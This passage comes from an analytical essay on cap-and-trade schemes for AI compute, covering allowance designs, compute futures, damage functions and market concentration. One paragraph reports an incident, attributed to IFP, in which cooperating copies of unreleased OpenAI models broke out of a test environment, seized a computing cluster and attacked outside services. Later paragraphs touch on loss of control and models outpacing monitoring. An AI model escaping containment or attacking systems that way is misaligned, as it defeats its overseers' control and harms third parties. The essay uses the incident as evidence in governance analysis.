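If k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, for example, the company uses 10 units of computation without the scheme and about 7.1 with it. If its allowances cover 10 units, it sells the 2.9 it doesn't use and is better off. If they cover 5, it buys 2.1 and is worse off. It breaks even with allowances for about 8.3 units, which fits Bornstein and Bedi's finding that the scheme benefits companies with a large enough allocation.

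The proof shows that a company uses less of something when it costs more. Because the model treats a company's electricity use per FLOP as fixed, the proof does not show that companies become more efficient, which is the purpose of the scheme. It also assumes that allowances have a price. If the regulator issues more allowances than companies would use anyway, the price b is zero and nothing changes.

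A more serious problem is that the proof treats the allocation F as fixed, while the allocation formula ties it to the number of FLOP a company uses. Suppose the formula uses the current year's FLOP and C is 1. Each extra FLOP then uses up one FLOP's worth of allowances but earns B/E more, so its net cost is a + b(1 − B/E). With the same numbers as before, the company's choice depends on its efficiency:

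| | Computation used |
|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 units |
| Fixed allocation | 7.1 units |
| Allocation follows use; company needs twice the benchmark electricity | 8.2 units |
| Allocation follows use; company exactly at the benchmark | 10 units |
| Allocation follows use; company needs two-thirds of the benchmark electricity | 14.1 units |

So an efficient company would compute more than it would without a scheme. Averaging over two years would only delay this effect, because extra computation this year would still bring extra allowances later.

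The total number of allowances also grows with use, so the scheme is not really a cap. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall every year as companies improve. But if it falls by 20% while computation grows by 50%, the regulator will issue 20% more allowances. They note that Google has cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold and that AI emissions are still rising because people use AI more. To limit the total, the regulator would have to fix it first and scale every company's share to fit.

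### Permits to build chips

The third proposal is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan in which countries agree to cap their total production of robots and compute. They auction permits to build either one, let companies trade the permits freely and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper treats this as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. A company has to buy its permit before it builds anything, which makes the charge harder to evade than a tax on chips it already owns. Ownership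 of the chips can still be highly concentrated under this plan.

The cap is loose by the standards of pollution markets, since it lets production quadruple every year. It is meant to slow growth enough for safety research and institutions to keep up. It initially excludes consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan calls for considering cap-and-trade for them, or a redesign that prevents their use in AI training, if production is heading for about twice its present level.

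A permit to build a chip does not limit how the chip's owner uses it. Plan A relies on monitoring and other parts of the international agreement to limit use, so the permits do not have to prevent dangerous training runs by themselves.

### Matching the cap to the harm

| Proposal | What an allowance covers | What it leaves uncapped | Main harm in view | What damage presumably depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
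| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training | Inference and smaller training runs | Misuse and weak safeguards | Total training compute, weighted by developer |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Electricity for customer inference | Training | Energy use, emissions and unequal access | Total electricity |
| Plan A | Building chips and robots | How owners use them | Superintelligence before anyone can control it | Total production |

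Of the harms that compute allowances might limit, those from energy use are the most like pollution, because carbon emissions have the same effect on the climate whichever company's queries cause them. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that each day OpenAI's queries use about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and cause around 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

But a cap on electricity is not a cap on carbon. If gᵢ is the carbon dioxide released per unit of company i's electricity, total emissions are

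g₁E₁x₁ + g₂E₂x₂ + …

and trade in electricity allowances keeps this constant only if every company has the same g. Suppose a data centre that runs on hydropower sells an allowance for 1,000 kilowatt-hours to one that uses average American electricity, which causes 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Total electricity use stays the same, and emissions rise by 810 pounds.

The assistance factor does not correct this, because it changes how many allowances a company receives but not how many it must hand in for each unit of electricity. Bornstein and Bedi object to a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres because it would penalise those with clean power, but their own allowances have the same defect.

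Capping the carbon itself would be simpler, and many governments already do this at power stations. Where such a cap exists, a separate limit on AI's electricity may do little for the climate, because another emitter can use the carbon allowances it frees.

Water use and local air pollution suit a tradable cap even less well, because the harm depends on where they occur. Bornstein and Bedi cite a projection that data centres will consume 1,200 billion litres of water in 2030, more than twice as much as now. A litre taken from a dry valley does more damage than one taken from a large river, and exhaust from a data centre's own generators harms mainly the people downwind. A national cap would not protect any particular town, for the same reason that a regional cap did not protect the most polluted place in St. Louis.

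Unequal access does not depend on the total amount of compute. If every company's compute fell by half, the small ones would be as far behind as before. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling allowances. However, only companies above the FLOP threshold receive allowances, so a university laboratory or a very small start-up would have none to sell.

Catastrophic misuse and loss of control are separate harms. Bornstein and Bedi worry that a few companies might reach human-level AI first and that nobody could then restrain them. Their cap would do little to prevent this because it exempts training and covers only inference for customers. A company could train a model of any size and run it internally for research without using any allowances. Christoph's scheme covers large training runs, but only by counting them toward the weighted total, which does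 not directly limit the size of any one run.

### Is one unit of compute like another?

A regulator can simply add up tons of carbon dioxide, but needs conversion ratios to add up compute from different chips.

A chip's maximum speed depends on which of its circuits are used. Bornstein and Bedi give the H100's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic as about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly a seventh of the usual figure of 10¹⁵. Both figures are correct. The lower one is for the chip's general-purpose circuits, and the usual one is for much faster circuits that only multiply matrices. A regulator who used the lower figure to convert chips into FLOP would undercount the compute used in AI training about sevenfold.

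How chips compare in speed also depends on the job. Suppose a new chip performs twice as many operations per second as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but four times as many when the work can be done with shorter, less precise numbers. If the regulator counts it as two H100s, a company whose work suits the shorter numbers needs allowances for only half the compute it uses. Companies would buy whichever chips the official ratios undercounted, and actual compute would rise above the cap.

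In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose an accounting method that a compute market could use, though they designed it to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log its chip-hours by type of chip and kind of work, convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. An outside auditor would then check the figures. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. That level of accuracy would be enough for many purposes, if the method achieves it in practice.

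They also sort compute by use, which is harder. They want to separate work that makes AI more capable from work that does not, but admit that the distinction is difficult to define precisely. In one made-up disclosure, 2% of a company's compute serves customers while also producing data for later training. That 2% falls on both sides of Bornstein and Bedi's line between inference and training. Answering a customer's question uses the same chips and the same FLOP whether or not the company later trains on the answer.

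Location affects what chips can do. A thousand chips linked by fast connections in one building are more useful for training a large model than a thousand scattered among small data centres, even if both groups can perform the same number of operations.

Compute cannot be stored like oil or copper, because the hours a chip sits idle are lost. But if the regulator permits banking, a company could save its allowances and use more compute later. Banking is fairly harmless in a carbon market, because a ton emitted next year warms the planet about as much as a ton emitted this year. But training methods improve, so the same number of FLOPs will usually produce a more capable model in two years than it would today.

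Good conversion ratios would therefore solve only the measurement problem. A regulator could know exactly how many operations two companies had performed without knowing whether they had done equal harm.

### Compute futures are not allowances

Financial exchanges are also trying to turn compute into a tradable commodity, but for a different purpose. CME Group (2026), the American operator of the world's largest derivatives exchange, announced in August that it would launch two futures contracts on 5 October, based on indexes of the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips. Each contract would represent a month's rent.

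Suppose a developer plans to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next spring and wants to lock in today's futures price of $2.50 an hour. It buys 1,000 contracts, which settle in cash rather than chips. If the index rises to $3, renting the chips for 730 hours costs $365,000 more than planned, but the developer gains the same amount on the contracts. If the index falls to $2, the developer saves $365,000 on rent and loses that much on the contracts.

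A developer can use chips without a contract, and owning contracts does not give a trader the right to compute anything. The number of contracts is also unlimited, since a buyer and a seller create a new one whenever they agree on a price. An allowance, by contrast, has a price only because the government restricts the supply.

If anything, CME Group's futures should increase the amount of compute. When CME first announced them in May, Don Wilson complained that the lack of a way to hedge had hampered spending on data centres. His trading firm, DRW, backs the company that compiles the indexes. Lenders that accept chips as collateral could also use the contracts to protect themselves if rental prices fall.

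By mid-November 2026, American regulators had not approved the contracts. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked for public comments in August and received more than 100 responses. The CFTC extended its review in September. On 4 November, CME agreed to extend the review by another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫*, from the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). Trading is unlikely to begin before early 2027. CME's rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) plans contracts based on an index from the start-up Ornn, but Newcomer reports that ICE does not have approval yet either.

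Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes a private trade in March based on the future rental price of H100s and an exchange in Bermuda that already offers compute futures.

The CFTC's doubts about compute are also relevant to allowances. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the agency is concerned that compute may not be standardised, interchangeable or widely traded enough, and that most rental prices come from unreported private deals. The same chip can cost different amounts in different regions, clusters and contracts. The agency also worries that a large supplier could manipulate an index.

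Allowances would avoid the first of these problems, because the law would define the unit and every allowance would be legally identical. The risk of manipulation would remain, because only a few companies train frontier models and any one of them might be able to move the price by itself.

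## Does AI risk grow with the largest training run or with total compute?

AI risk probably does not depend on total compute alone, so trading compute one for one could increase the risk even if the total stays the same. The largest training runs tend to produce the models with new abilities, while the rest of a developer's compute affects how fast its models improve and how many copies can work at once. All of these effects depend on who holds the compute.

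### Four damage functions

Let c₁ stand for the compute that developer 1 uses, c₂ for the compute that developer 2 uses, and so on. Suppose for the moment that each developer puts all its compute into one training run. Harm could then depend on these amounts in four simple ways:

1. Harm depends on the total, D(c₁ + c₂ + …). If a small developer sells compute to a large one, harm stays the same, as it does for a uniformly mixed pollutant.
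2. Harm depends on the largest run, D(max(c₁, c₂, …)). Any sale to the largest developer raises harm. A sale between two smaller developers changes nothing unless the buyer overtakes the leader.
3. Harm is a sum over developers, f(c₁) + f(c₂) + …, where f gives the harm from one developer's run. If f rises faster than compute, so that each extra FLOP in a run adds more harm than the one before, a sale from a small developer to a large one raises the sum. If f rises more slowly, so that each extra FLOP adds less, the same sale lowers it.
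4. Harm depends on how many developers are above a danger threshold T. A sale raises harm if it lifts the buyer over T and lowers harm if it drops the seller below T. If a developer below T sells to one already above it, nothing changes.

Take three developers that use 60, 30 and 10 units of compute, with a danger threshold of 25. In one trade, the middle developer sells 20 units to the largest. In another, the largest sells 20 units to the smallest.

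| Measure of harm | Before (60, 30, 10) | Middle sells to largest (80, 10, 10) | Largest sells to smallest (40, 30, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest run | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Sum of squares (f rises faster than compute) | 4,600 | 6,600 | 3,400 |
| Sum of square roots (f rises more slowly) | 16.4 | 15.3 | 17.3 |
| Developers above the threshold | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Total compute is the only measure that neither trade changes. A regulator who thinks the largest run matters would forbid the first trade and welcome the second, and one who wants few developers above the threshold would do the opposite.

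A trading ratio would be harder to set than it was for plants U and R. U did three times as much damage per ton as R, however much each emitted. If risk grows with the sum of squares, the damage from one more unit depends on how much the developer already uses. When the middle developer sells to the largest, the right ratio therefore starts at 2:1 and rises with every unit sold. Even if the middle developer gave up all 30 of its units, the largest could add only about seven without raising the sum. If only the largest run matters, no ratio works, because a smaller developer's cuts don't make a larger run safer.

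### The case for the largest run

Scaling laws relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it. Bornstein and Bedi use a version in which a run with compute x has a loss of x⁻ᵏ, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP has a loss 10ᵏ times lower than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If k were 0.05, the loss would be about 11% lower. Ten separate runs of 10²⁶ FLOP use the same total compute as the larger run, but each produces a model with the higher loss.

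This formula alone doesn't imply that large runs are disproportionately harmful. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, so the gain per FLOP shrinks as a run grows. If harm rose in proportion to the fall in loss, f would rise more slowly than compute, and moving compute from smaller developers to the largest would lower the sum.

The case for the largest run therefore depends on what models can do. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but practical abilities improve unevenly. OpenAI's early models in the development of GPT-3 could barely add, subtract or multiply, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Critics say that such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer hides gradual progress. According to the article, however, all-or-nothing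 measures are often the ones that matter. This seems right for at least some dangerous abilities, because a hacker gains little from an attack that almost works.

Sastry and colleagues also observe that new capabilities often appear first in frontier models, which use the most compute. A possible recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in building exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP and that much of the improvement came from larger or better initial training. He based the figure on Anthropic's overall compute supply. A run of that size would roughly match the long-run trend, so it's hard to attribute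 an unusual jump in capability to size alone.

Lawmakers have built their rules around the compute behind a single model:

- The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The count includes initial training, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the production of synthetic training data.
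- California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A 2023 American executive order also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have treated a covered model as a new covered model if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

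Neither law in force limits compute or adds a developer's separate runs together. A company could train twenty unrelated models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, using 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all, and every model would stay below the European threshold. The laws resemble the fourth damage function, except that they count models instead of developers.

But lawmakers' choice of a per-model threshold is weak evidence about how harm arises, because they also had practical reasons for it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can estimate training compute in advance, that others can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares small companies and universities. It recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". A regulator could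 instead set a threshold for owning hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes this from a limit on training, since the owner can use the same hardware to train models or run them.

### Most compute does not go into final training runs

The first argument for looking beyond the largest run is that most of a developer's compute can go elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates from media reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs of OpenAI's released models at 9.6% of the research and development figure, or about 7% of all its compute spending. The rest of the research and development compute went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never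 released.

Denain and Wu convert a run's FLOP into dollars by dividing by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. For example, if chips run at a quarter of peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, costs about $22 million.

The OpenAI estimate is rough. Its spending figures come from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. GPT-4.5 is the largest cost among the final runs. Epoch AI estimated that cost by assuming the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even with the highest values for chips, time and rent, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

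Denain and Wu point out that spending also isn't the same as FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for errors. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

The pattern is similar at two Chinese developers. Denain and Wu estimated from the companies' stock-market filings that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

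More recent figures for the largest developers show how much compute goes to research, but do not separate final runs from experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that served customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and the outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A cap on customer inference like Bornstein and Bedi's would have missed most of Anthropic's compute.

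OpenAI's accounts show a similar pattern, though they cover more than compute. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year and $7.5 billion on the direct costs of its products. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at around $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

Experiments affect risk because they produce the methods that improve the next model. A developer that never increased its largest run could still make much more capable models by running more experiments. This is a serious objection to the second damage function.

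This is a much weaker argument for using the world's total compute, because experiments normally help the company that runs them. If harm depends on the most advanced developer's total compute, a sale from a small developer to that developer raises harm, just as it does when harm depends on the largest run. The world total would be the right measure only if research results spread so fast that it didn't matter who obtained them.

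Denain and Wu say some results spread between companies through publications, rumours and training on the output of other companies' models. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. If followers learn a lot from leaders, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

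Another defect of the first function is that it counts every operation equally, including those outside the frontier developers. An operation used to sort photographs would add as much danger as one used to train a frontier model.

### When a smaller run gives a better model

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a model that improved on its predecessor with a smaller final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, though neither figure is public.

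Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training teaches a network to predict very large amounts of data. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and extra post-training became unusually productive.

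Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give a model that cost only $20 million to pre-train the same performance. The saving varies by benchmark. OpenAI could probably have gained more by applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments.

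GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat the best competing models. A regulator who monitored only the largest run would therefore have missed leading models trained with less compute.

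These examples also suggest that risk depends more on a developer's total compute than on the size of its largest run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

The gap between size and capability may have been temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon make up a large part of the training budget, and any further increase would again require a larger total run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model released in September 2026, credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which is consistent with that forecast.

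Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to say where one run ends. Much of the training consists of the model generating attempts, which is inference. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

Extra compute after training can also raise capability, if a developer lets a model reason for longer or samples many answers and chooses the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a legal threshold as capable as models above it. The main limit is that many of these techniques stop helping beyond some point. If someone multiplied the usual inference compute of a model like GPT-4 by 100,000, most of the extra might add little, and getting past that limit takes skilled research. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that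 heavy inference sometimes uses as much compute as a small training run, and describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but cannot be the only form of regulation.

Inference scaling gives a buyer another reason to gather compute. A thousand people who each ask a model one short question can together use as much compute as one person who has it work on a hard problem for days, but only that person might get an answer the model couldn't otherwise give.

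### Copies and automated research

Once a developer has trained a model, it can run many copies at once. Bornstein and Bedi's example model has half a trillion weights and needs about 10¹² FLOP per token, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. If an H100 manages 10% of its peak speed, it can run two copies. The 300,000 H100s that could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months could then run about 600,000 copies.

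If one copy of a model trained with r FLOP can do harm a(r), then n copies acting separately can do n × a(r). The size of the training run determines a(r), and the compute available for inference determines n. Harm done by separate copies is the type of AI harm most like a uniformly mixed pollutant. If a model is freely available and its copies work alone, for instance by writing fraudulent emails, total harm may be roughly proportional to the total compute used to run it. Even then, the harm also depends on whether the owner of the chips screens out criminal users.

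Copies of an AI model that cooperate may do more harm than the same number working separately. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an incident in July 2026 in which several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A developer with enough compute to run thousands of cooperating copies could face a risk that a hundred small developers with the same total compute would not.

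Copies can also do AI research. According to IFP, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate it by 2028. In one Anthropic test on an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. IFP considers the evidence less clear on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. It also finds little evidence so far that partial automation has sped up progress overall. Anthropic's measurements show its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

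The more research AI does, the more compute can substitute for human researchers. A company that buys allowances can then use AI for more research without starting a large training run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses this possibility to argue against only delaying training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the next run would use all of them at once. He calls the accumulated methods a "software overhang" and favours limiting the compute that companies use for AI research.

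The argument is persuasive if research continues at full speed during a delay, though some of the accumulated methods might fail when developers first try them at scale. Like the evidence on experiments, it suggests that risk grows with the compute inside each company. A hundred small companies that kept their findings secret from each other would probably discover less than one company with all their compute, because they would repeat each other's experiments.

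### The harm from a FLOP changes over time

The harm from a FLOP can grow as training methods improve, unlike the damage from a ton of sulphur dioxide. This weakens both the cap and the limits on banked allowances. If current algorithms are A times as efficient as the old ones, a run of c FLOP has the same effect as A × c FLOP with the old ones. Because A keeps rising, a cap on c does not stop A × c from growing.

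Published estimates of this improvement differ, partly because they measure different things:

- Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.
- Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses a factor of about 3 a year, from an earlier study of language models.
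- Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of GPT-5 implies a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training from reasoning methods alone. This was a single advance, and the estimate rests on limited data.
- For running models, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks of many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much of this work.

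The first two estimates describe steady progress in training, and the difference between them is small compared with the tenfold jump that reasoning methods may have brought. The last figure also reflects better hardware, because it compares different measures of chip performance. No single rate is safe enough to write into a cap for a decade.

Even the steady rates would quickly undermine a fixed cap. If a given capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, in three years it will take about 6 × 10²⁵ at the slower rate and 4 × 10²⁵ at the faster. To hold the most capable model the cap allows at the same level, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 60–67% every year. In the earlier example with 60, 30 and 10 units, a threefold improvement lowers the danger threshold from 25 units to about 8, so the number of developers above it rises from two to three even though nobody has made a trade or used more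 compute.

A cap might slow this improvement by limiting experiments. To test this, Barnett collected 36 pre-training advances used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each advance, he estimated how many operations the experiments in the original paper took and how powerful the hardware was.

Many of the advances took little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that most language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, less than a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. Nine of the 36 advances took a negligible number of operations. One of the nine was ZeRO, a method of training across many chips, but testing it required hardware with the computing power of about fifty H100s. Barnett estimates that about half the advances would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute that trained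 GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and that about half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s.

His method probably understates the compute needed for the advances, because it leaves out failed experiments, most later tests at scale and the earlier research on which each paper built. It also covers only pre-training and omits secret work at companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

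The compute used for an advance has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among advances that used a significant amount. If that continues, the typical advance of this kind will take around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a tight cap could then slow research noticeably. But a cap loose enough to allow current frontier runs would leave plenty of compute for experiments of that size, so research would continue and the harm from each FLOP would keep rising.

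Algorithms also differ between companies. If developers 1 and 2 have algorithmic efficiencies A₁ and A₂ and use compute c₁ and c₂, the relevant total is A₁c₁ + A₂c₂ + …, which has the same form as the formula for a non-uniformly mixed pollutant. Trading allowances then leaves harm unchanged only if the buyer and seller are equally efficient. If the buyer is twice as efficient as the seller, the allowance does twice as much harm after the trade, even when harm depends only on the total.

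### Misuse, loss of control and concentration of power

IFP sorts the dangers of faster AI progress into three kinds, and they respond differently to a transfer of compute.

For misuse, the largest run matters most at first, because a model must be able to help with an attack before anyone can use it for one. Later, the number of people with access matters more. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that frontier abilities were likely to become widely available without restrictions in less than a year. If that remains true, transferring compute to the leading developer means that the first dangerous model arrives sooner, and so does access for everyone who might misuse its abilities. Transferring compute away from the leader delays that model but may allow more developers to build dangerous models, some with weaker safeguards. IFP worries most about fields such as biology, where defences may take longer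 to build than attacks. Delay is more valuable in those fields, which is a reason to give more weight to the largest run.

Loss of control could begin with a single developer. If p₁ is the chance that developer 1 loses control of a dangerous model, p₂ the chance for developer 2, and so on, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

When the individual chances are small, the total risk is close to their sum, so the third damage function applies. Two developers with a 1% chance each give a total of 1.99%. Suppose one buys the other's compute and the seller's risk falls to zero. The trade makes the world more dangerous if the buyer's risk rises to 3%, but safer if it rises only to 1.5%.

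No one has measured whether concentrating compute is more dangerous than spreading it across developers. Having fewer developers means fewer chances for a mistake. But more compute gives a single developer a more capable model, more copies that can cooperate and faster automated research. These three effects would make p, the risk from one developer, rise faster than its compute, and IFP is concerned that models may improve faster than their developers can build ways to monitor them. Concentration therefore looks like the greater danger here, though the argument is theoretical.

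Concentration of power depends on differences between developers, so none of the four functions describes it properly. If every company's compute doubled, the leader would be no further ahead in relative terms. A better measure is the leader's share of the total. With a binding cap, the total is fixed, so each allowance the leader buys raises its share. IFP worries in particular that a company might keep its best models for its own use while the public gets weaker ones. The leader could widen that gap by using its allowances entirely for internal research, without any training run larger than the previous year's largest.

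## Who would end up holding the allowances?

A compute market would move allowances to the developers that expect to earn the most from extra computation, often those already in the lead.

### Four developers and 100 allowances

Suppose four firms share a cap of 100 units of compute, and each starts with 25 allowances. The value of c units of compute is 4 ln c to firm A, 3 ln c to B, 2 ln c to C and ln c to D, where ln is the natural logarithm. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 stand for anything that makes compute more profitable to one firm than another, such as better researchers or more customers. Because value is logarithmic, each doubling of a firm's compute adds the same value, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

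For a firm with weight w that holds c units, one more unit is worth w/c. When each firm holds 25 units, one more is worth 0.16 to A and 0.04 to D, so both gain if A buys from D at any price in between. Trade ends when one more unit is worth the same to every firm. If that common value is p, the firms hold 4/p, 3/p, 2/p and 1/p, or 10/p in total. The cap is 100, so p is 0.1.

| Firm | Before trade | After trade | Payment | Net gain |
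|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | pays 1.50 | 0.38 |
| B | 25 | 30 | pays 0.50 | 0.05 |
| C | 25 | 20 | receives 0.50 | 0.05 |
| D | 25 | 10 | receives 1.50 | 0.58 |

Total value rises from 32.19 to 33.25, total compute stays at 100 and every firm is better off. In a market for a uniformly mixed pollutant, that would settle the matter. But the largest holding has risen by 60%, and the damage functions from the previous section disagree about what that does to risk. If each firm puts all its compute into one training run, the results are:

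| Measure of harm | Before trade | After trade |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Largest run | 25 | 40 |
| Sum of squares | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Sum of square roots | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| Developers at or above a threshold of 25 | 4 | 2 |

The result in the last row is sensitive to the danger threshold. With a threshold of 25, trade halves the number of dangerous developers. With a threshold of 26, no developers are dangerous before trade, but two are afterwards. So a government could set a cap low enough to make equal shares safe, and trade would still let some developers reach the danger threshold.

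The firms' values also measure only what each firm can pay. A university laboratory that studies AI safety might do more good with ten units than A does, but it has no revenue to bid with. Anthropic, by contrast, planned to spend up to $567 billion on compute, Forlini reported from its share prospectus in October (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

### A prize for being first

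The logarithms leave out any reward for being ahead of the others, such as faster research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a frontier company can run more copies of the best models to speed up its own work, which could widen its lead in capability even if its lead in compute stayed the same.

A prize does not always concentrate compute. Suppose the prize is worth 1, about the same as the total gain from trade above, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the compute. One more allowance raises any firm's chance by one percentage point, so every firm values it 0.01 more. The price rises to 0.11, and the firms still hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 allowances.

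The result changes if the prize goes to whichever firm has the most compute. B would pay about 1.00 to go from 30 allowances to just over 40, and the extra compute would be worth 0.86 to it in ordinary use. B would therefore gain by overtaking A if the prize were worth more than 0.14. To stay in front, A has to keep buying until overtaking it would cost B more than the prize is worth. If B can buy at the going price, A reaches that point at about 51 allowances, which leaves roughly 25 for B, 16 for C and 8 for D. A loses about 0.7 on the extra allowances but keeps a prize worth 1.

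The largest holding has now doubled instead of rising by 60%. Real prizes probably fall between these two cases, since a small lead in AI is worth something but rarely wins the whole prize.

### Buying allowances to keep rivals out

The analysis so far assumes that each firm treats the price as fixed. Montgomery's proof that the initial allocation does not affect the outcome depends on this assumption, which is unrealistic with four firms. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market in which one firm is large enough to move the price. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, explains Hahn's model and surveys later work.

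A large buyer knows that each extra allowance it buys raises the price of all the others it is buying, so it buys fewer than it would if it had no effect on the price. A large seller holds some back to keep the price up. A large firm's power over the price disappears only if it starts with exactly the number of allowances it would hold in a competitive market, because it then has no reason to trade.

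Applied to the four firms, the model treats A as the large firm and the others as price-takers. If A holds c allowances, the others share 100 − c at a price of 6/(100 − c). A firm that starts with a allowances then chooses c so that

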